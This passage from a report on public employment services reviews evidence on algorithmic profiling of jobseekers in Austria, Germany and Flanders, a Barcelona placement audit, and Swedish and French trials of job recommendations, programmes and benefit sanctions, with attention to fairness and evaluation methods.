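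The agency also described the score as a "second opinion" that the caseworker could correct. The agency had reason to want corrections, since the model left out motivation and social skills. Allhutter and colleagues saw a conflict between this defence and the promise of efficiency, because caseworkers were supposed to save time while also explaining the classification to each client, discussing it and justifying any change.

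AMS relied on precision as its measure of the system's quality. For a selection of the models, Synthesis reported precision of 80–84% for group A and 81–91% for group C. It gave no figure for group B, and none showing how many people the models had failed to place in groups A and C who belonged there. AMS said it had set the cut-offs so that misclassified people would tend to end up in group B. This protects clients, because people wrongly placed in group B still get full support. It also makes high precision easier to achieve for groups A and C, as in the example above where the model flags only 100 people.

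Allhutter and colleagues worked from documents and had no client records, so they could show how the design would treat a given client but not how many clients it would misjudge. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) made the first such count in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*. They rebuilt the young-adult version of AMAS from its published weights and applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna in 2014. They kept 30% of these people for testing. AMAS would not have put young adults in group C, so each person could only be placed in A or B.

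The model was right about 67% of the people in the test. Predicting that nobody would find work would have been about as accurate, because only about a third of them did by the short-term definition. Only half of the people the model placed in group A found work, compared with the 73% expected in the agency's documentation. The model also identified only 15% of the people who did find work. Most of the others would have received support they may not have needed, which costs the agency money but does them little harm.

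For a young client, the harmful mistake is to be placed in group A and then fail to find work. This happened to 7% of those who stayed without a job, and nearly all of these misclassified clients were women. The reported differences imply that the model put about 21% of the women in group A and only 2% of the men. Young women in Vienna did find work more often than young men, by about nine percentage points, but the model greatly exaggerated the gap. Being female raised the score in this version, the opposite of the bias that critics had noticed in the main model, but this would still have deprived women of support.

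Achterhold and colleagues then tried several methods of reducing the bias. One method, which set separate cut-offs for women and men, reduced the gender gap in harmful mistakes from 19 percentage points to 4. But it also raised the overall rate of those mistakes from 7% to 11% and lowered precision from 50% to 38%. The paper calls this loss of performance tolerable, though young men who lost support under the corrected model might disagree.

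These figures are rough because the test group had about 200 people, and the model put only about 20 of them in group A. The researchers also had to guess at some inputs. For example, they assumed a woman had care obligations if she had a child. AMS never released its full procedure. The results also do not apply to older clients, for whom AMAS used different weights and a third group.

### German and Flemish records

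Germany's employment service does not regularly use a comparable profiling model, but it has very good data. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) used a 2% sample of the country's labour-market records to find out what such a model would do. The sample contained 643,690 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2016, of which 15.2% lasted more than a year. The researchers trained four types of model on spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on the 89,710 spells from 2016. The models used 157 pieces of information about each client's background, work history and last job, but not gender or nationality.

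The best model used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. When it flagged the 10% of unemployment spells with the highest predicted risk, 37.4% of the flags were correct, and it identified 29.2% of the spells that became long-term. When it flagged 25%, it identified 57.6% of the long-term spells, but only 29.6% of the flags were correct. Its overall accuracy at the 10% cut-off was 84.7%. Flagging nobody would have been 87.2% accurate, because only 12.8% of the 2016 spells became long-term. The model was still useful, because clients flagged at the 10% cut-off were about three times as likely as the average client to become long-term unemployed.

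Kern and colleagues also compared how often the model would flag different groups under three rules. The third rule, inspired by Austria, flags the middle half of the risk scores. The figures are differences in percentage points for the best model:

| Rule | Women compared with men | Foreigners compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual long-term unemployment | +1 | −2 |
| Flag the top 10% | +3 | −6 |
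| Flag the top 25% | +7 | −12 |
| Flag the middle 50% | −3 | +23 |

Under both high-risk rules, the model exaggerated small real differences between the groups, even though its inputs did not include gender or nationality. Deleting sensitive fields does not make a model neutral, because other inputs can carry the same information. Here, work histories did so, since they tend to differ between women and men and between Germans and foreigners.

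The rule for flagging clients mattered more than the choice of model. If flagged clients receive help, foreign clients would get less of it than Germans when the agency focuses on those at highest risk, and far more when it focuses on those at medium risk. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers looked only at clients with a high-school diploma.

These differences show how often the model flags people in each group, but not how often it is wrong about them. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024) examined this in the later journal version and found that the models could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups. The outcome measure also has a problem similar to the one in the Greek data, because a German spell ends when a person stops being registered, whether or not that person has found a job. If foreign clients more often leave the register for other reasons, such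 as moving abroad, the records will make their prospects look better than they are.

The Flemish service, VDAB, already uses a model that scores clients about five weeks after they register. *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (Desiere and Struyven, 2020) compared an early version with simpler rules for identifying people at risk of being unemployed for more than six months. The model was more accurate than the rules, but its errors were spread less evenly across groups. At its most accurate setting, people of foreign origin who went on to find work were 2.6 times as likely as others who did so to have been wrongly classed as high-risk. Disabled and older clients also had more false positives. The model did not include origin itself, but it included closely related information, such as language skills.

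Desiere and Struyven describe a trade-off between accuracy and equity. The difference in false positives between disadvantaged groups and other jobseekers grew as the predictions became more accurate, and shrank under a stricter cut-off. An agency can therefore reduce the difference by flagging fewer people, but it will then miss more of those who need help, including some from the disadvantaged groups.

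In Flanders, VDAB used the scores to decide whom to telephone first, so a false positive meant an early call from a caseworker. Clients may have welcomed the call or felt watched, so a false positive did not necessarily harm them. According to Struyven's slides in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, the harm depends on whether the agency offers support or monitors jobseekers. If VDAB had used the same scores to decide whose job search to check, the extra false positives would have burdened people of foreign origin who were managing well.

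The German and Flemish results describe particular models and labour markets. VDAB can retrain its model, and today's machine-learning methods are better than those of 2020. But work histories will still be linked to group membership, and a better model can still detect that link.

### When predictions change who gets help

All these tests use records of clients whom the model had not yet affected. Once an agency acts on the scores, it changes the outcomes the scores were meant to predict.

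Suppose the agency in the 1,000-client example gives intensive help to the 300 people it flagged, and the help gets 30 of the 180 correctly flagged clients into work within the year. The records now show 150 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. Measured precision has dropped from 60% to 50% because the help worked, even though the model has not changed.

The opposite can happen when the agency withholds help from people the model flags. Suppose 30 of the 120 people the model wrongly flagged would have found work with the agency's usual support but do not find it without that support. They now count as correctly flagged, so precision rises to 70%. An agency that checked only this figure would conclude that its model had improved.

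Austria's ombudsman board wrote of AMAS that if the predictions of poor prospects kept proving correct, the agency's support had not improved those people's chances. Allhutter and colleagues feared that staff might come under subtle pressure to keep the predictions accurate, and that the results would feed back into the system each time Synthesis updated it with new data. Retraining can also cause problems when flagged clients receive help that works. Because those clients found jobs, the new model may assign low risk scores to similar clients, who then lose the help. Developers can avoid this only if they record which help each client received.

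The help jobseekers already receive distorts the scores in the same way. Achterhold and colleagues point out that an Austrian client's predicted chance of finding work was not the chance of finding it unaided, because caseworkers had been sending people on courses throughout the years covered by the training data.

A model that treats two groups equally in a test can therefore treat them unequally in use. In *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, Zezulka and Genin (2023) argue that an agency should instead predict how its whole policy will affect existing inequalities. Their method needs three quantities for each type of client: how common that type is among women and among men, how often such clients have stayed unemployed with and without a given programme, and how likely they are to get a place on it under the new policy. Multiplying these together and adding up the results gives the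 expected rate of long-term unemployment for each sex.

One paper illustrates its method with an invented employment service that has programme places for 40% of its clients. Care obligations, which 60% of women and 20% of other clients have, raise the risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points. A good education and a place on the programme each lower it by 20 points. When the service assigns places at random, 56% of women and 44% of other clients become long-term unemployed, a gap of 12 points.

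The service then trains a model and tries two policies. Under a Flemish-style policy, it gives the places to the highest-risk clients, who are the people with care obligations. The gap shrinks to 4 points, with 52% of women and 48% of the others becoming long-term unemployed. Under an Austrian-style policy, it gives the places to people in the middle, and the gap grows to 17 points, with rates of 58% and 41%. Overall long-term unemployment barely changes under either policy. Both policies use the same model, so testing the model alone could not have revealed the difference between them.

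The numbers are invented, and the programme helps everyone equally, which real programmes do not. If courses really were useless for the people at highest risk, as AMS believed, the Flemish-style policy would waste course places. The method also assumes that programmes keep working as well as they did before and that the records contain everything that influenced both the old decisions and the outcomes. A caseworker who sent only motivated clients on a course would break the second assumption. Zezulka and Genin do show that an agency can make such a forecast before it switches a system on.

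The German study suggests that retraining a model to keep up with the labour market need not take much old data. On the standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.770 when trained on six years of records and 0.763 when trained on 2015 alone. Training only on the 2015 records did not reduce the differences between groups.

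### From vacancy to employer in Barcelona

Profiling decides how much help a client gets, but clients can also lose out when an agency selects candidates for a vacancy. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) audits the placement service run by Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

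The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy with its requirements, pay and hours, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words, then runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst reads the matching profiles that TalentClue returns and draws up a shortlist. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

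Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell found much larger differences between women and men at the stages between registration and hiring.

The balance of women and men in the pool was close to that of the city's workforce. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the workforce, but almost none appeared in the data at any stage. They may not have registered, searches or employers may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Their near-total absence looks more like a limit in the data than the result of thousands of separate decisions, but Galdón-Clavell could not determine the cause.

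The vacancies matched with women's profiles had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men's. Women's concentration in lower-paid sectors explains only part of this gap, because it also appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12. It was largest in internet and technology, at €2,012.

Galdón-Clavell compared groups by dividing one group's shortlisting rate by the other's. Under American guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is treated as a sign of adverse impact. Neither European nor Spanish law sets such a threshold.

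| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse when competing for other jobs. The difference was also large in some male-dominated sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist. Their share also fell in industry and metalworking, energy, and logistics. It rose in healthcare, where they were already a large majority, and did not change significantly in the remaining 15 sectors.

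Age had a less regular effect. Women were shortlisted less often than men in every age group, but the gap did not widen steadily with age. The ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 0.94 among candidates aged 16–25, 0.87 at 26–35 and 0.93 at 36–45, before it dropped to 0.77. The youngest candidates had the lowest shortlisting rate overall, and the 46–55 group had the highest.

Candidates with more education were shortlisted about 40% less often than high-school graduates. Many of the vacancies may have been for entry-level jobs, so employers or analysts may have thought these candidates overqualified. Most of the better-educated candidates were women, so such a preference would affect women more even if nobody considered their sex.

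The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved from about 18% to about 9%. The lower overall rate alone would have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved. The records show no deliberate change that would explain this improvement. Audits of the same service in 2017 and 2022 would have reached quite different conclusions.

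The results for smaller groups are much less certain. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of those from other EU countries and 6.48% of those from outside the EU. The data didn't cover language skills or whether foreign qualifications were recognised, and origin was missing from 14.5% of records. The audit also reports that the non-EU group had 242 people and that Barcelona Activa forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. Even one person would be 0.4% of 242, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

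Non-binary candidates were shortlisted 3.51% of the time, compared with 11.89% for men. The non-binary figure is based on 285 entries and about ten shortlistings. None of the non-binary candidates reached an employer, but at the rate for Spanish candidates, only one or two would be expected to. Galdón-Clavell calls the findings on origin and on non-binary candidates indicative.

Even the firmer results do not show who or what caused the differences. The records contained no qualifications, skills or work experience, so a woman and a man competing for the same engineering job may have had quite different CVs. Gender was missing from a quarter of the records. The statistical tests also treat every entry as a separate case, although one candidate can account for many of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell argues that the gap in full-time jobs cannot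 reflect women's preferences, because analysts choose the matches. But, as she says elsewhere in the audit, she could not separate the effects of the candidates' characteristics, the platform and the analysts.

Much of the information needed to tell who was misjudged or filtered out was never recorded. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the search words, the filters or the reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people to the auditors or to the agency that relies on it. No one recorded which candidates a search had left out, so an analyst would have been no more likely than Marta's caseworker to notice a good candidate whom a filter had removed.

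The agency also did not systematically collect information on what employers did with the shortlists. This weakens the reassuring result as well as the worrying ones, because the equal shares of women and men among those hired are based only on the outcomes that happened to reach the agency. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody can now find out how often they did. Galdón-Clavell recommends that the agency log searches and shortlisting decisions, and that public bodies refuse to buy platforms whose makers will not open them to inspection.

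## Field experiments: recommendations, targeted help, job-search requirements and sanctions

Tests on past records can show which clients a model misjudges, but not whether clients do better once an agency uses it, because that depends on what the agency does with the predictions. Even a perfectly accurate model will get nobody into work if the agency sends everyone with a high risk score on a useless course. A crude list of vacancies might still help a client if it includes a job she would otherwise have missed.

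To measure the benefit, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same clients without the tool. Comparing people who used a service with people who did not is unreliable, because those who try something new may already be keener to find work. Vikström (2026), in *Evaluating active labour market policies using randomised control trials*, says this kind of selection is why labour-market programmes are hard to evaluate. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning the tool at random. If enough people take part, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that no database records. Any later difference in employment that is too large to be chance is an effect of the tool.

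Trials can need a very large number of people to detect a small gain. Suppose 60% of clients would find work without a tool, and the tool raises this by 0.4 percentage points. A trial would need about 240,000 people for that gain to be twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual test for ruling out chance. With 2,000 people, the gain would have to exceed 4 percentage points to pass the same test.

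A trial that randomises individual clients can show a benefit even when no more people are working, because a client who sees a recommendation may take a job that would have gone to someone in the control group. Researchers can check for this displacement by also randomising whole local labour markets.

### Recommendations on Sweden's public job site

The largest trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022 on Platsbanken, the Swedish employment service's job site, which carries almost all the country's vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a system that suggested vacancies viewed by people with similar click histories. It described each user and each vacancy with 128 numbers, which it adjusted every day to reproduce the clicks of the previous 30 days. The system did not use people's previous jobs or education, because data protection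 law, as usually interpreted, did not allow the agency to use its registers for this purpose. It also left out the most popular vacancies to avoid sending everyone to the same employers.

The researchers randomised both users and vacancies. Half of the 1.9 million users could see a box headed "Suggestions for you", and half of the 605,000 vacancies could appear in it. Each of the 59 million recommendations the study is known for pairs a registered jobseeker with a vacancy. Only about a quarter of these could be shown, because both the jobseeker and the vacancy had to be in the treatment group, and the rest served as comparisons.

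Users who could see the suggestions clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often than the control group and applied for them 31% more often on the same day. But they clicked on other vacancies slightly less, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%, and their total applications did not rise significantly.

Employment data were available for about 245,000 registered jobseekers. In the control group, 60.5% had some earnings in the months after joining the trial. The share was 0.4 percentage points higher in the treatment group, a relative increase of 0.7% that the sample was only just large enough to detect. Average monthly earnings were also slightly higher in the treatment group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

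Recommending a particular vacancy made a client 10% more likely to end up at that workplace, mostly because people took a recommended job instead of another one. Allowing for this, Le Barbanchon and colleagues put the net gain in employment at 2%. The gain would have been 3.1% if the extra applications had succeeded as often as those people would have made anyway. These figures come from a preliminary version of the study. Another abstract by Le Barbanchon and colleagues gives estimates of 0.6% for employment and 5% for ending up at the recommended workplace.

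The researchers found no clear evidence of displacement. Vacancies left out of the suggestions got somewhat fewer clicks in markets where the system was running, but the difference could have been due to chance. Employers with more recommended vacancies did not hire significantly more people either, so it is uncertain whether the system increased total employment. A Danish trial that gave jobseekers advice about occupations and vacancies did find considerable displacement when most people in a local labour market received it.

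### The French trials

France's employment service runs a site called La Bonne Boîte, which lists firms that are likely to hire even if they have not advertised a job. In late 2019, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues emailed about 534,000 jobseekers links to up to eight of these firms (*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, 2024). Another 267,000 jobseekers got no emails. The researchers chose the firms with a model that weighed how many people each firm was likely to hire, how far the job was from the jobseeker's own occupation, and how many other jobseekers would contact the firm.

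About 64% of recipients opened an email and 25% clicked on a link. In a follow-up survey with a 26% response rate, respondents reported applying to about 7% of the recommended firms. The researchers estimate that the emails accounted for only one percentage point of that 7%, because many clients already knew the site or would have applied anyway.

The emails had no significant effect on the overall chance of finding work within four months. The follow-up ended at that point because France went into lockdown in March 2020. The chance of getting a short-term contract rose by 0.14 percentage points, or about 1%, but this result was only marginally significant. Applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to an average firm on the site, but Behaghel and colleagues estimate that it still took 143 extra applications to produce one hire.

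Two later trials, reported in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of ranking vacancies. Of about 250,000 jobseekers invited by email in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region in March 2022 and June 2023, nearly 50,000 agreed to take part. Each participant got a list of ten vacancies produced by a randomly assigned algorithm. Because every participant got a list, the trials can show which list worked better but not whether any list was better than none.

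One algorithm, modelled on the agency's own system, scored vacancies against the client's stated wishes and profile. Occupation and skills made up two thirds of the score. Another used machine learning to predict which vacancy would lead to a hire. On average, the vacancy ranked first by the hiring model came 2,027th under the stated-wishes score. The median chance that an application would succeed was about 2% for vacancies chosen by the stated-wishes score and 6% for those chosen by the hiring model.

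In the first trial, clients clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen to match their stated wishes and applied for 0.45% of them. A list that combined the two rankings got about 15% more clicks and higher ratings than the stated-wishes list. For the second trial, the researchers trained a model on clients' past applications and used its output to improve the hiring model. Both new algorithms led to about twice as many applications as the stated-wishes list.

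Hires were too rare to show which algorithm was best. The first trial produced only three hires. In the second, the stated-wishes list led to about four hires per 10,000 recommendations. One combined list had roughly three times that rate, but the difference was only weakly significant. An agency that chooses an algorithm by clicks or applications is therefore assuming that more of these will lead to more jobs, and the Swedish results suggest that the gain in jobs may be much smaller.

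### Voluntary suggestions and compulsory referrals

All these recommendations were voluntary. Clients could ignore the box on the Swedish site or delete the French emails without risking their benefit, and most did not apply for most of what they saw. The measured effects therefore come from applications people chose to make.

In the French researchers' model of job search, a client weighs the value of a job and her chance of getting it against the effort of applying and the discouragement of rejection. Suppose a job is worth 100 points more to her than continuing to search, applying subtracts 2 points, and a rejection subtracts another 1. With a 6% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.06 × 100 − 0.94 × 1 − 2, or about 3 points, so she applies. With a 2% chance, the expected gain is about −1, so she does not.

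This client loses almost nothing from a suggestion with a 2% chance of success, because she can skip it. If the same job is a compulsory referral, she is a point worse off if she applies and may lose benefit if she does not. The formula that Bied and colleagues use to find the best ranking counts only the cases where the client would want to apply. An agency that turns the top of such a list into referrals can no longer rely on that formula, because its clients cannot skip a job without risking their benefit.

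Applications made under threat may also succeed less often. In Sweden, even the extra applications that people made voluntarily had a lower success rate. In France, applications for jobs in a client's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those in neighbouring occupations. This is a problem for rules that make people search more widely the longer they are unemployed. Behaghel and colleagues also cite a 2022 evaluation by van der Klaauw and Vethaak, which found that requiring people to search more broadly could have negative effects.

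A referral might still help someone who has stopped looking, and the voluntary trials cannot rule this out. To find out, an agency would have to send the same vacancies to two randomly chosen groups, as suggestions to one and as referrals to the other, and compare the groups' employment, earnings and lost benefits.

### Predictions for caseworkers in Switzerland

An agency can also give its predictions to caseworkers and let them decide. Switzerland tested this with the targeting system it later dropped, which suggested the most promising programme for each client. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluated a pilot in several employment offices, where a random half of the caseworkers used the system and the other half worked as before. The sample had 35,390 jobseekers, according to *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in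 Switzerland*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

Caseworkers kept full discretion over the choice of programme and largely ignored the predictions. The experiment therefore showed little about whether clients would have done better if caseworkers had followed the advice. It did show that giving caseworkers predictions may not change their decisions.

Caseworkers may have had good reasons for ignoring the system. They could have known about a health problem or childcare arrangement that was missing from the records, or that the recommended course was full. But in a more recent study, the Uppsala economist Lovisa Rambjer found that when caseworkers did not follow an algorithm's recommendations, help went less reliably to the people who most needed it and employment fell. Errors in the predictions could not fully explain why help was targeted less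 well.

### Rusta och matcha and its disputed evaluation

Sweden has also run a large trial of the help itself. Under Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"), a programme launched in March 2020, private providers spent up to a year helping clients find work or education. The state paid providers a daily fee, plus a bonus if the client stayed in work or education for at least four months. The Swedish employment service used a statistical assessment tool to help choose participants, and randomised clients whose predicted chances of finding work were close to the cut-offs.

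The trial tested the programme, but it cannot show whether the assessment tool chose the right people, because everyone in every group had already gone through the tool. To find that out, the agency would have had to select some clients with the tool and others another way.

The trial compared the programme with the agency's basic support among 20,388 clients judged closer to the labour market, and with the agency's more intensive help among 74,693 clients judged further away. IFAU, a research institute under the employment ministry, published the evaluation with the agency in October 2024. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* (2026) reports that the evaluation found no positive effect on earnings or lasting employment in either group, and that the programme cost considerably more. Paying providers a higher rate for clients with the same prospects made no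 difference either. The government responded by telling the agency to cut the programme's costs and improve its results.

In March 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv, which represents Swedish employers, published a reanalysis by Angelov and Daunfeldt (2026), *Effektutvärdering av fristående leverantörers matchningsinsatser*. They pointed out that many clients had not received the help they were randomly assigned. In the closer group, 55% of those assigned to the programme took part in it, as did 24% of those assigned to the agency. In the further group, the figures were 54% and 12%.

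IFAU had compared everyone assigned to the programme with everyone assigned to the agency. This measures the effect of assignment, known as the intention-to-treat effect. Angelov and Daunfeldt wanted the effect of taking part, for those clients whose participation depended on the assignment. The basic formula is:

Effect of taking part = effect of assignment ÷ difference in participation between the two groups

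In the closer group, participation differed by 31 percentage points (55% − 24%). If assignment raised employment by 1 percentage point, the estimated effect of taking part would be 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2 points. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so the division does not make the result more certain.

These are some of the estimates, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

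| Outcome (source of data) | Closer to the labour market | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Employed after 6 months (tax records) | +3.8 (−0.4 to 8.0) | +1.9 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Employed after 12 months (tax records) | +3.1 (−1.1 to 7.3) | −0.5 (−2.3 to 1.3) |
| Employed after 18 months (tax records) | −3.0 (−10.0 to 3.9) | −1.2 (−4.0 to 1.5) |
| Work or education within 6 months (agency records) | +7.4 (3.1 to 11.7) | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.6) |
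| Work or education within 14 months (agency records) | +6.7 (0.4 to 12.9) | −0.1 (−2.0 to 1.9) |
| Education within 14 months (agency records) | +1.5 (−1.1 to 4.1) | −2.6 (−3.9 to −1.3) |

Angelov and Daunfeldt stress that 24 of their 30 estimates are positive, but 21 of the intervals include zero. Seven intervals are entirely positive and two are entirely negative. Of the seven positive intervals, six are based on the agency's own records and one on tax data.

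IFAU had already questioned those records in its original report. It argued that the agency's registers might be updated more often for people in the programme than for those who stayed with the agency, and that the more reliable tax data showed no gain. Angelov and Daunfeldt call this speculation and note that the agency uses the same records to pay providers. But paying providers this way gives them a reason to make sure every job is registered, which would make the programme look better in these records than it was.

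They also accuse IFAU of changing its main outcomes after it had access to much of the data, and of leaving out figures for work or education within six months, an outcome for which its text acknowledged a positive effect. These are fair complaints about method. But their own approach assumes that assignment affected clients only by changing whether they took part. This assumption is less secure because they found that providers' payment levels differed between the two groups, even among people in the programme.

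The reanalysis shows that IFAU's result is consistent with a useful effect on participants, particularly in the first six months. It does not establish that there was one, and it finds no lasting gain in employment. It did not examine IFAU's cost calculations. The agency replaced the programme with a revised version in April 2023, and an evaluation of that version is due by January 2027.

### Emails, agreements and the threat of sanctions

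Agencies can also try to make clients search harder. From June 2020 to June 2022, Arbetsförmedlingen emailed two thirds of all newly registered unemployed people in Sweden once a month for six months, around the time their activity reports were due. Some got supportive messages and others controlling ones. The trial covered more than 200,000 people, and 72% of recipients opened the emails, according to *Sometimes an email is not enough*, an article from the Luxembourg research institute LISER.

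Supportive and controlling messages both made people more likely to meet the reporting requirements, but neither helped them find work, so the number of reports submitted would be a poor measure of the campaign's success. The supportive messages reduced applications and slightly lowered employment. One likely explanation, according to *Motivating job seekers. A field experiment* (2026), is that clients concluded the agency was less strict than they had thought. The controlling messages backfired among people who had said at the start that they were intrinsically motivated.

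Written warnings had no clear effect in another trial, described by Van den Berg (2026) in *Investigating the impact of integration agreements on labour market outcomes*. The trial randomly assigned new recipients of means-tested benefits to three groups. One signed a job-search agreement that set out the legal consequences of breaking it, another signed an agreement without that notice, and the third had no agreement for the first six months. On average, the groups did not differ in how many people found work or left welfare.

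### Strict and lenient caseworkers

A study published by IFAU in October 2026 found a more positive result for enforcement. It used records of just over 100,000 Swedish jobseekers from 2014 to 2017, when caseworkers reviewed the monthly activity reports. According to *IFAU* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Kollega, having a strict caseworker raised the chance of finding a job within two months by 10%.

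Caseworkers rejected 7% of reports on average, but strict ones rejected 13% and lenient ones only 2%. The researchers used these differences as a natural experiment. If clients get a strict or lenient caseworker more or less by chance, the two groups of clients should be similar, and any difference in how soon they find work should come from the caseworker. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because nobody assigned the caseworkers by lottery. Strict caseworkers might also differ in other ways, such as being better organised.

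The 10% is a relative increase. If 20 out of 100 clients would find work within two months with a lenient caseworker, about 22 would with a strict one. Rambjer, one of the study's authors, also told Kollega that the chance of finding work doubled for people whose reports were rejected because they had a stricter caseworker. This is consistent with the 10% increase, because strict caseworkers rejected 11 more reports per 100 than lenient ones. If the chance of finding work doubles for about 11% of clients and stays the same for the rest, the average rises by about 11%.

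Realtid's *Tuffare granskning av arbetslösa ger fler jobb* (2026) reports that clients under stricter review applied for more jobs and found better ones, at least as measured by income. This goes against the common worry that pressure makes people take the first bad job they can get. But average income can rise even if some clients earn less, and income doesn't measure whether the work suited the person's health or training.

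A rejected report brought closer checks, a risk of losing benefit and more contact with the employment service, and the researchers could not tell which of these led people to apply for more jobs. Andersson (2026), in *Hårdare kontroller fick fler i jobb*, emphasises this uncertainty and the small size of the increase. If the extra contact produced the effect, an agency could offer more meetings without cutting anyone's benefit.

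### What sanctions do to earnings and health

Research on sanctions has mostly used administrative records rather than trials. Lombardi (2019), in *Threat effects of monitoring and unemployment insurance sanctions*, studied two reforms that made the Swedish rules much stricter at different times for different groups. Men and long-term unemployed people found jobs faster under the stricter rules, but women did not. Sanctioned people also found work sooner, but this explained very little of the reforms' overall effect. Most of the effect came from people who had not been sanctioned, who may have been reacting to the threat of sanctions or to the closer monitoring.

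*The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (Pattaro and colleagues, 2022), the broadest recent review, covers 94 quantitative studies from high-income countries. The labour-market studies consistently found that sanctions increased employment in the short term. Their longer-term findings were less favourable, with worse and less stable jobs and more people leaving unemployment without finding work.

An agency that counts only how many people leave the register will miss that last outcome, as with the Greek records. IFAU's study measures work and income instead. But a higher average chance of work does not show what happened to clients who lost benefit and still had no job two months later.

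Pattaro and colleagues also found that sanctions were associated with material hardship and health problems, and found some evidence of harm to children. Few of these studies could show cause and effect. People with poor health may be more likely to miss a meeting and be sanctioned, which would produce the same association even if sanctions did no harm. The evidence on health is therefore weaker than the evidence on employment, but the possible harm is serious and most employment studies do not measure it.

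IFAU's finding on income and the review's finding on job quality may both be right. Stricter checks in Sweden often meant a warning or more contact, while many of the studies in the review looked at people who had lost money. Someone who has lost a month's benefit can't wait as long for a suitable job as someone whose caseworker has told them to apply for more jobs.

### Automated and human decisions

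None of these studies compares automated sanctions with decisions by caseworkers, and no published trial appears to do so. *Centralization of monitoring services in unemployment insurance systems* describes a research project by VATT, Finland's institute for economic research, with IFAU as a partner, on a reform that included semi-automated processing of activity reports. The change drastically reduced the staff resources needed for monitoring, but it was unclear whether it led to better or longer-lasting jobs. The project set out to study the reform's effects, not to randomly assign similar cases to software or a person.

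The strict-caseworker study cannot fill this gap. Its data end in 2017, before Sweden's automatic check covered every report, and its caseworkers judged whether people had looked for suitable work. Clients they rejected could respond by applying for more jobs, whereas a client like Marta had already applied but her proof never reached the agency, so a sanction could only reduce her income.

An agency could run the missing trial on cases its software has already flagged. It would randomly assign half of the clients to be sanctioned directly and the other half to get a phone call from a caseworker first. Besides jobs and earnings, it would need to count the penalties later overturned and the people who left the register without work. If sanctioning clients without a call seems too harsh for an experiment, that is also a reason not to do it routinely.

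## Studies of caseworkers and clients

A phone call before a sanction protects a client only if the caseworker has time to listen and is willing to overrule the software. Agency records seldom show whether these conditions are met. When a decision matches the software's score, the caseworker may have checked the score carefully or clicked "accept" without reading it. Researchers have to watch caseworkers at work and ask them about it to find out which.

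*Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, draft of June 2024) reviews peer-reviewed studies of this kind in English. The review started with 2,893 articles from five databases and ended with nine. Three are about Denmark, two about Germany, and one each about Sweden, France, the Netherlands and Britain. The researchers in these studies interviewed caseworkers, observed them at work or ran workshops. Only four of the studies included jobseekers.

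Few of the nine studies are about profiling in the narrow sense. The French study examines a statistical profiling tool, but others cover a data dashboard in Rotterdam, German case-management systems and Swedish software that automates routine steps. Some findings are therefore about databases that are awkward to use, and would hold even if the agency made no predictions.

### Workload and discretion

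Sirman-Winkler and colleagues conclude that such software tends to add administrative work, although agencies usually expect it to save time. Danish caseworkers spent half their time collecting information from different systems and recording what they had done. One kept a separate Word document for every client because the case system could not show several notes at once. In Rotterdam, work coaches searched old files by hand for details the dashboard needed, and did not always have time to finish.

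Interviews and observation can show how a job changes, but not how long the same work would have taken without the software. The review recommends quantitative methods for that question. In Sweden, for example, clients needed an electronic ID from an outside organisation to log in, so front-desk staff could no longer log in for them. The agency gave these staff the title "customer resource" and told them to get as many people as possible to use the online services. Some used their remaining freedom to spend longer with clients who had no smartphone or could not read the Swedish instructions.

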